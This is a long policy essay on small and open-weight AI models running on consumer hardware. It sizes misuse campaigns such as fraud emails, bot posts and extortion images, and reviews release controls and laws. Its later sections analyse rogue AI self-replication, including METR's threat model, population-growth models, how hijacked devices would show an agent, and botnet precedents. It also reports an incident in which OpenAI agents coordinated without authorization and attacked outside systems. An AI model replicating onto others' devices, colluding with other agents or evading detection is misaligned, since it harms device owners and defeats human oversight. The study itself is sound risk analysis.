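For gaming cards, the critical period is roughly the capability lag, which is 6 to 16 months by recent estimates. It may be longer for hacking, since small models are weakest at long and difficult coding tasks. Developers can fix a lot of software in a year, but Pilz and colleagues warn that some abilities favor the attacker. For example, even an excellent protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped design.

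Kembery argues in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) that policy had come to depend on a "Big Compute" view of AI. On that view, regulators have few developers to watch, can use training compute to identify models that may be dangerous, and can trace the physical hardware. Kembery names five trends that undermine this view: small models, models that nobody has reported to regulators, models that users improve after training, decentralized training and use, and open weights. Kembery is cautious about how fast this will happen, because small models could stop improving.

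Both accounts are mainly about the cost of training, which open weights have made less important. Kembery cites a projection that by 2029, training a model as good as the best of 2024 would cost about as much as a family car. But by 2026, people could already download free models that beat the best of 2024 on many tests. In Pilz and colleagues' basic model, people can use only the AI models they train themselves. If a leading developer publishes its weights, though, the critical period ends that day for everyone with suitable hardware.

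### Puri's simulated campaigns

Puri's study examined how quickly models are shrinking and how much computing harmful campaigns would need, and found that most of these campaigns would fit on consumer hardware.

Puri collected the average scores on six tests for more than 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard. For each date, Puri took the models above a given score and recorded the size that a quarter of them fell below. For models scoring above 35%, that size shrank about tenfold in a year.

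This measure has weaknesses. If people upload many variants of existing small models, the recorded size falls even though the best small models haven't improved. Scores were also low, with the best model on the leaderboard averaging only 52%, and Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models for the tests. But the rate is believable because the densing law, which rests on a different method, implies that the size needed for a given score falls almost elevenfold a year.

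For the second part, Puri based four simulated campaigns on real cases:

| Campaign | Real case | Simulated output | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent emails to a company's staff | A 2015 fraud that cost the company Ubiquiti over $46 million | 2,500–25,000 messages | 15–30 days |
| Political posts by bots | About 65,000 posts by 13,000 accounts around the Brexit referendum | 50,000–100,000 posts | 15–30 days |
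| Fake sexual images for extortion | DeepNude, an app from 2019 | 75,000–150,000 images | 50–100 days |
| Phone fraud with a cloned voice | Scams reported in 2023 | One spoken reply | 1–2 seconds |

Puri measured the computing that text, image and speech models use on an Nvidia V100, an old data center chip, then varied the sizes of the models and the campaigns thousands of times. To allow for uncertainty, Puri multiplied the upper estimates by ten and divided the lower ones by ten. For every campaign, a single V100 or an M2 Ultra, a chip in Apple's desktop computers, could handle most of the resulting range. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, had more capacity than even the highest estimates required.

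A calculation supports the result for text. The largest email campaign needs 25,000 messages of 500 tokens each, or 12.5 million tokens. A good gaming card generating 40 tokens per second would finish in under four days. With Puri's tenfold allowance for research and reasoning, three cards could finish in 15 days without batching.

It is less certain whether small models are good enough for these campaigns. Puri assumed models with 2 to 30 billion parameters and says nobody has fully proved that models of that size could carry them out. The evidence is strongest for persuasion. In one study that Puri cites, models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. Another study found AI-written fraudulent emails as convincing as those written by human experts, but it used Claude 3.5, a much larger model. Small models have improved a great deal,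 so it now looks safe to assume they can handle short messages.

The bigger omission is everything a campaign needs besides computing. In the email simulation, the attacker already controls company email accounts, and the bot campaign needs thousands of social media accounts. Reports of real frauds rarely identify the model the criminals used, so we can't tell from them how many have moved from online services to their own hardware. Puri has shown that computing isn't an obstacle to these campaigns, but not that they would succeed.

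Governments can't simply lower the computing thresholds in current policy, Puri explains, because a limit low enough to stop the bots would also stop ordinary research and business. Puri states that five ordinary uses of AI each take more computing than any of the campaigns, which seems overstated. At two operations per parameter, writing 65,000 posts of 75 tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 68,000 trillion operations. By Puri's figures, a day of transcribing calls at a small call center takes at most 100 trillion. But predicting the structures of 559 proteins takes 100,000 to 1 million trillion, and training an ad recommendation system takes up to 10 million trillion.

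### Developers still decide what to release

The models people run at home come mostly from companies with data centers. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Thinking Machines trained its Inkling model from scratch on Nvidia's latest AI hardware, partly with data generated by other open models such as Kimi K2.5. Governments can regulate such developers even if they can't see who uses the models.

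This control weakens once a good model's weights are public. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that fine-tuning a model typically takes less than 1% of the computing used to train it originally, and that distillation can produce a comparable model with far less computing than the original required.

Training may also spread out. Developers now improve reasoning models partly by having them attempt many problems and learn from the successes. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that making those attempts is inference, so consumer hardware can contribute over an ordinary internet connection. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) proposes dividing all of training into pieces small enough for consumer devices. Rahman studied whether developers could train a model like Llama 3.1 405B on many small clusters, but allowed each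 cluster the power of 16 H100s, far more than any household has. For now, training is concentrated, which lets governments influence future models but not the copies already in circulation.

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it no longer controls every copy. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes moving toward publication in stages. The company first offers the model through an online service that it monitors. It can also let customers fine-tune the model on the company's own machines, and give vetted defenders and safety researchers deeper access. Before publication, the company can watch how people use the model and cut them off at any stage. It publishes the weights only if the evidence supports doing so, because it can't take them back.

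Before releasing Inkling and Inkling-Small, Thinking Machines tested both models itself and had four outside organizations look for dangerous behavior. It also trained versions of the models to comply with harmful requests. Users can fine-tune an open-weight model to remove its refusals, so testing only the unmodified model would understate what people could do with it. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one graphics chip and $200. The versions trained to comply were no better at hacking or weapons-related tasks than existing open-weight models, and Thinking Machines concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add much risk.

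That standard compares each release with what is already available. It is reasonable for a company whose models are behind the frontier, since withholding them would achieve little. But if every developer uses it, one careless release raises the level of risk that the standard permits for all the others. Thinking Machines also admits that it hasn't decided what evidence to require before moving a model from one stage to the next.

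The closed stage of a release can be short. On November 5, 2026, Thinking Machines Lab offered Inkling 2 Small with closed weights and planned to publish the weights the following week, once outside testing was complete. A week gives testers a chance to stop a bad release but gives everyone else little time to prepare. A longer delay would help defenders more, provided no competitor publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

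Developers might also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. Thinking Machines cites early experiments in which removing documents about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons reduced dangerous abilities without affecting unrelated ones. Filtering looks most promising for facts that a model can't work out, because a capable enough model might still deduce some of what was removed. It is particularly attractive for small models, which have little room for facts anyway.

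### The companies between a model and its user

Ansari concludes that fine-tuning defeats safeguards inside a model, but that controls outside it can survive. Several kinds of company are in a position to apply them:

| Company or service | What it could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face | Test, label or remove models | People keep the copies they already have |
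| App stores and operating systems | Refuse apps or require safeguards in them | On most computers, owners can install what they like |
| Chip makers | Restrict some uses through drivers | Games and harmless AI use the same calculations |
| Relays and servers of pooled networks | Refuse members or requests | A person running a model alone doesn't need them |
| Payment services | Stop paying the owners of devices | They matter only to paid networks |

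These controls are strongest on phones, where Apple and Google decide which apps appear in their stores and which models come with the phone. They are weakest on gaming computers, which matter more for the harder kinds of misuse because they can run much better models.

Chip makers have tried restricting consumer hardware before. In 2021, Nvidia sold a gaming card designed to run at half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, but within weeks the company accidentally published a driver that lifted the limit. Mining was also easy to detect because it is a specific, repetitive calculation. A chip does the same kind of arithmetic whether a model is writing a fraudulent email or helping with homework, so a driver would have to inspect the text to tell the difference.

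An operating system could monitor what people write on their own computers, but Sastry and colleagues wanted to avoid that kind of intrusion. Removing a harmful model from a popular site or rejecting an app built for extortion is much less intrusive. These steps won't stop a determined criminal who already has a copy, but they can reduce casual misuse.

Cloud companies also keep some influence. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) observes that people who need a lot of inference may have to rent it, which gives providers a reason and an opportunity to check their customers' identities. This influence shrinks as distilled models on people's own hardware become good enough for more tasks.

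### Where harmful acts become visible

A model on a private computer does little damage until its output reaches someone else. The bots in Puri's example posted on a social network whose operator could see all 13,000 accounts. Fraudulent emails pass through mail services, and stolen money usually passes through banks. A model may help someone design a virus, but making it requires a laboratory and materials. Controls at these points don't depend on knowing which model was involved or where it ran.

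Puri therefore recommends strengthening these places as well as testing models for dangerous abilities. Defenders can use AI to find weaknesses in software and detect cloned voices, and governments can safeguard the materials and data that the worst attacks need.

This protection has gaps. A fraudulent phone call can sound much like ordinary telemarketing, and victims of sexual extortion may be too ashamed to report it. Small organizations often can't afford good defenses. Services also tend to notice harm only after it has begun, which may be acceptable for spam but not for a biological attack. For harms that society couldn't repair, Sastry and colleagues prefer controls that apply before the misuse. When people can run a model at home, the main controls left are over the release of its weights and access to dangerous materials.

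### Which laws reach small models

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer then has extra duties. A common estimate of training is:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 27 billion parameters would have to train on about 62 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. Alibaba reported 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models. Small models can therefore stay below the threshold even as they become more capable.

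The Act also covers smaller models. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 treat the use of about 10²³ operations in training as a sign that a model is general-purpose. A 27-billion-parameter model passes that level after training on about 0.6 trillion tokens. The developer of a general-purpose model has basic duties, such as publishing a summary of the training data, but some of these duties don't apply to open models.

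The United States has concentrated on exports. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes a January 2025 rule that added controls on model weights, but only for certain advanced closed-weight models. In May 2025, the government announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the government formally abolished the weight controls in November 2026.

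Later US rules cover both chips and those who rent them. In January 2026, the government began reviewing exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists customer checks and safeguards on remote access among the conditions. The November rule covers data centers in other countries that Chinese companies use over the internet. BIS (2026), the US export-control agency, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using such arrangements to get around the limits on chip shipments.

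The November rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to certain data centers. It applies when a data center, or several linked ones, provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. It would take 15,000 gaming cards to reach it, based on the rough averages in the estimate of the world's devices.

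| Rule | What it covers | Effect on a small model running at home |
|---|---|---|
| EU systemic-risk duties | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | None for most small models |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Models trained with more than about 10²³ operations | Duties for the developer, lighter for open models |
| EU bans on certain uses, from February 2025 | Harmful manipulation and other listed practices | Apply regardless of the model's size |
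| US control on model weights, 2025–2026 | Certain advanced closed-weight models | None, and no longer in force |
| US remote-access rule, November 2026 | Chips for data centers serving companies from embargoed countries | None |
| US Take It Down Act, 2025 | Publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones | Applies regardless of the model's size |

The rules that cover small models apply either to the developer or to harmful acts such as fraud and extortion. The Take It Down Act requires online platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, so part of its enforcement doesn't depend on finding the computer that made them.

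## Whether AI could persist on devices whose owners have not agreed

Laws and release controls restrict what people do, such as the developer who publishes a model or the criminal who uses it. They would do much less against an AI system that nobody was running on purpose. In the most worrying version of dispersal, such a system runs on other people's computers and copies itself faster than anyone can remove the copies.

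In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Koba Sato and colleagues (2023) used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for an AI's ability to persist in this way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) breaks it into making money, acquiring computing resources, installing and maintaining copies, and adapting to obstacles. An agent can meet the 2023 definition without escaping from its developer, because its weights may already be available. Kinniment and colleagues worried that copies outside human control could spend what they earned on making more copies, fine-tuning themselves or even training successors, which would make the possible damage hard to bound.

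### METR's rogue replication argument

Kinniment and colleagues' group later became METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do. In November 2024, METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* examined how such a population might grow. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A capable model gets out, because its developer publishes the weights or someone steals them.
2. Some copies start to act without anyone controlling them.
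3. They earn money and spend it on chips, which run more copies.
4. They hide well enough that the authorities can't shut most of them down.
5. The population becomes large enough to do serious harm.

METR found no decisive barrier to AI agents replicating on a large scale. It thought their population could reach thousands or even millions of human-equivalents, each doing as much work as one person. METR gave email fraud against businesses as an example of how the agents could earn money, and 5% of that market would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They might also buy ordinary gaming cards, which METR estimated made up about 10% of the world's inference computing.

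The income estimate looks generous. Victims reported about $2.9 billion in losses from this kind of fraud to the FBI in 2023, and 5% of that is $145 million. Before electricity costs, that amount would buy about 72,000 gaming cards at $2,000 each. Each card could run one copy of a 20 GB model, or several copies more slowly. Tens of thousands of agents are therefore more plausible than millions, at least in the first few years.

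METR later gave the scenario lower priority because it wasn't clear that replication would add much to the harm. The most dangerous agents might not need many copies to do serious damage. For example, an agent that could help someone build a biological weapon would be disastrous even if it never copied itself.

The agents METR describes mostly pay for their hardware. Hijacking people's devices would save them that money, but they would have to find devices that can run a capable model without the owner noticing.

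### What has been argued since

In 2025 it was still reasonable to object that models weren't capable enough. *The AI Risk Spectrum* noted that GPT-5 had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes, while autonomous replication was thought to require completing tasks that take weeks. But in November 2026, METR estimated that the best public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours, a figure doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they would reach two 40-hour working weeks in about half a year. Models that fit on a gaming card would get there later because they lag behind the best models in capability.

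*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a catastrophically dangerous system with these abilities could be extraordinarily difficult to shut down once released. But it accepts that some systems might spread widely without being able to do large-scale harm.

An agent might not need to copy its model to each device it spreads to. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from early 2026, points out that the text distinguishing one agent from another can be about 50 KB, while the model's weights may take up a terabyte. The text fits on almost any device. Copies whose text happens to make them better at spreading would also become more common, so the problem could get worse even if the underlying model did not improve.

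Such an agent is vulnerable because it relies on a model running somewhere else. The model's provider can refuse the agent's requests, a hosting company can close its server, and payment services can cut off its money. According to the essay, shutting these agents down would range from simple to very difficult, and would be hardest when they use open-weight models and hosting that no single company controls. The essay compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses, which cost a lot but don't threaten civilization.

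Whether a population grows also depends on how fast it loses members. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model this with an equation from ecology:

change in population per round = N × (κq − μ)

Here N is the number of agents, q is the chance that an agent's attempt to add more succeeds, κ is the average number of agents a success adds, and μ is the share of all agents that disappears each round. If a success adds two agents and a fifth of the population disappears each round, the population grows only if more than 10% of attempts succeed, whatever its size.

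Larger groups of agents succeed more often if they share what they learn. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, a group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time but would have to succeed 20% of the time to replace the agents it loses. With a modest gain from collaboration, a population below about 463 agents dies out and a larger one grows. They conclude that safety tests on small groups can't rule out growth in large ones. OpenAI has run 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover at most 16 agents working together.

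The figure of 463 is only an illustration and is very sensitive to the model's assumptions. If defenders removed agents one and a half times as fast, the same group would need a 30% success rate, and the critical size would rise to about 21,000. The model also assumes that suitable hardware never runs short and that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one, both of which are doubtful for home devices.

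### What an owner would notice

A capable model is a much more demanding guest than ordinary malware:

| | Ordinary malware | Phone-sized model (4 billion parameters) | 27-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | Usually a few megabytes at most | 2 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Download time at 50 Mbit/s | About a second | 5 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Memory while running | Usually little | About 3 GB | About 20 GB |
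| Signs on the device | Often none | Heat, and a battery that runs down in hours | Loud fans, and games that stutter or won't start |

A gaming card that drew 350 W continuously would add about $45 a month to the electricity bill at US prices. Running the card at lower power would be less noticeable but would get less work done.

A network operator would see less than the device's owner. A 13.5 GB download looks much like the download of a new game, and the text that a model reads and writes takes up very little bandwidth. But a million such downloads would total 13,500 TB, and the site supplying the file would probably notice. The network operator might notice if the agent used its connection for something such as sending spam or attacking other computers.

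Crawley and Tanaka cite cryptojacking, in which criminals use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, as a precedent for agents that steal computing power. Some owners don't notice the mining, even though it keeps their machines busy for long periods. But mining software can run on modest hardware, whereas a capable model needs a lot of memory.

The newsletter Import AI (2025) argues that language models are so large that AI-driven malware would have to live as a parasite on its host machines. It expresses hope that early prototypes will make people think about how to isolate the AI systems already on their devices. Isolation will matter more as manufacturers build in better models, since malware that could use them wouldn't need a large download.

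### The record of botnets

Criminals already run large networks of hijacked devices, called botnets. Some of the best-known ones are:

| Botnet | Active | Reported size | Hardware | What authorities and companies did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet | 2014–2021, then revived | 1.6 million computers in under a year | Windows computers | Police from eight countries seized servers and made arrests |
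| 911 S5 | 2014–2022, revived 2023–2024 | 19 million internet addresses | Home Windows computers | US-led operation seized servers and arrested the alleged operator |
| Mirai | From 2016 | About 600,000 at its peak | Cameras, video recorders, routers | Its creators pleaded guilty, but others reused the code |
| Raptor Train | 2020–2024 | Over 260,000 | Routers, cameras, storage devices | The FBI took over its servers and disabled the malware |
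| BadBox 2.0 | Exposed in 2025 | Over 10 million | Mostly TV boxes and other cheap Android devices | Google sued the operators |
| XCPE | Dismantled in 2026 | 1.3 million, with access to over 10 million more | TV boxes | Google and its partners took down the control servers |

The sizes aren't directly comparable, because the 911 S5 figure counts internet addresses over many years, and one computer can use many addresses. The table also overrepresents long-lived botnets, because those that disappear quickly attract little attention.

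The XCPE botnet is a good example of what hijacked home devices are usually used for. According to Krebs (2026), in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*, the boxes came with malicious software already installed, and Google concluded that their Chinese manufacturer was responsible. The software secretly rented out the owner's internet connection and committed advertising fraud, neither of which needs much computing power. The infected boxes were in more than 200 countries, and Slashdot's *Cops Bust Botnet of 1.3 Million Android TV Boxes* (2026) describes how a coalition of security firms worked with Japan's National Police Agency to disrupt the network.

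TV boxes typically have 1 to 4 GB of memory, part of which Android needs, so most couldn't hold even a model small enough for a phone. Pooling the boxes wouldn't help much. If each could spare 1 GB, Kimi K3 would need 1,400 of them. With a delay of 30 ms between boxes, the network alone would add 42 seconds to every token.

Emotet and 911 S5 are more relevant because they consisted of ordinary computers. But based on the earlier estimate of the world's devices, only about 1% of personal computers have a gaming card with enough memory for a 20 GB model. A botnet the size of Emotet would include about 16,000 such computers. If each were usable for four hours a day, they could run about 2,700 copies at once on average. The same botnet could run nearly 190,000 copies of a model small enough for a phone, but models that small can't yet handle long agent tasks.

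Botnets can also recover after being taken down. Emotet was spreading again within a year of the arrests. A population of AI agents could be harder to stop because it would have no operator to arrest and perhaps no central server to seize. But it would still depend on unpatched security flaws and on owners who kept using the infected machines.

### Competition from stronger models

In an online exchange in 2026, one skeptic argued that whether a rogue model could persist would also depend more on its ability relative to other models than on its absolute ability. Someone with sole access to GPT-3 in 2011 could have become rich, but a business built on it today would lose to competitors using the latest models. A small model running on whatever hardware it could find would likewise compete for hosting and income with far larger models backed by companies and governments. Even Kimi K3 is expensive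 and technically difficult to run privately, and the best models keep getting larger.

Another participant replied that it was unwise to assume models wouldn't become more efficient. Future models could need much less computing power and still be able to break into computers, make money and copy themselves. They could also write conventional malware to do part of the work, so not every machine would need to run a capable model. The skeptic answered that the rivals would improve too.

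Small models lag behind larger ones by a steady amount, so they will probably become able to replicate eventually, but they would still be at a disadvantage against stronger rivals.

That disadvantage would limit a rogue population's income more than its survival. At BeeNet's price of $0.056 per million tokens, a hijacked card writing 100 tokens per second would earn about 48 cents a day from honest work, if it could find customers. Fraud pays better, but human criminals with stronger models would be competing for the same victims, which makes METR's assumption that rogue agents could take 5% of a fraud market less convincing.

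Agents on stolen hardware pay no rent, however, so they could survive on an income too small to interest a company. They would still have to compete with human criminals for the best machines. Police and companies put more effort into removing software that does more damage, such as disrupting hospitals or banks, so a small population that caused little trouble could last for years.

### What has happened so far

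In the 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's own agents coordinated without authorization. Crawley and Tanaka describe how the agents set up a message board inside the company's infrastructure, shared the vulnerabilities they found and coordinated attacks on outside systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later warned that a swarm of such agents could take over internet infrastructure through persistent botnets. The agents in the incident used frontier models on OpenAI's computers, not small models on hijacked home devices.

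AI agents have copied themselves to other machines in laboratory tests, though experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought it was too soon to panic.

People's criminal use of open-weight models is much better documented. In early November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents, as Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Experts had by then seen a surge in newly discovered software flaws but no matching rise in attacks exploiting them.

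Three weeks later, the NCSC said AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the agency attributed the attacks' low cost largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The software worked faster and searched more thoroughly than unaided human attackers, but the NCSC had seen it exploit only familiar kinds of weakness.

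The statement doesn't establish how much of this ran on consumer devices, since criminals can also rent servers for open models, but it shows that attackers don't need the best models to cause more trouble. The NCSC found that standard security practices would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It described the current tools as noisy and easy to detect, but warned that this could change if future versions are designed to be stealthier.
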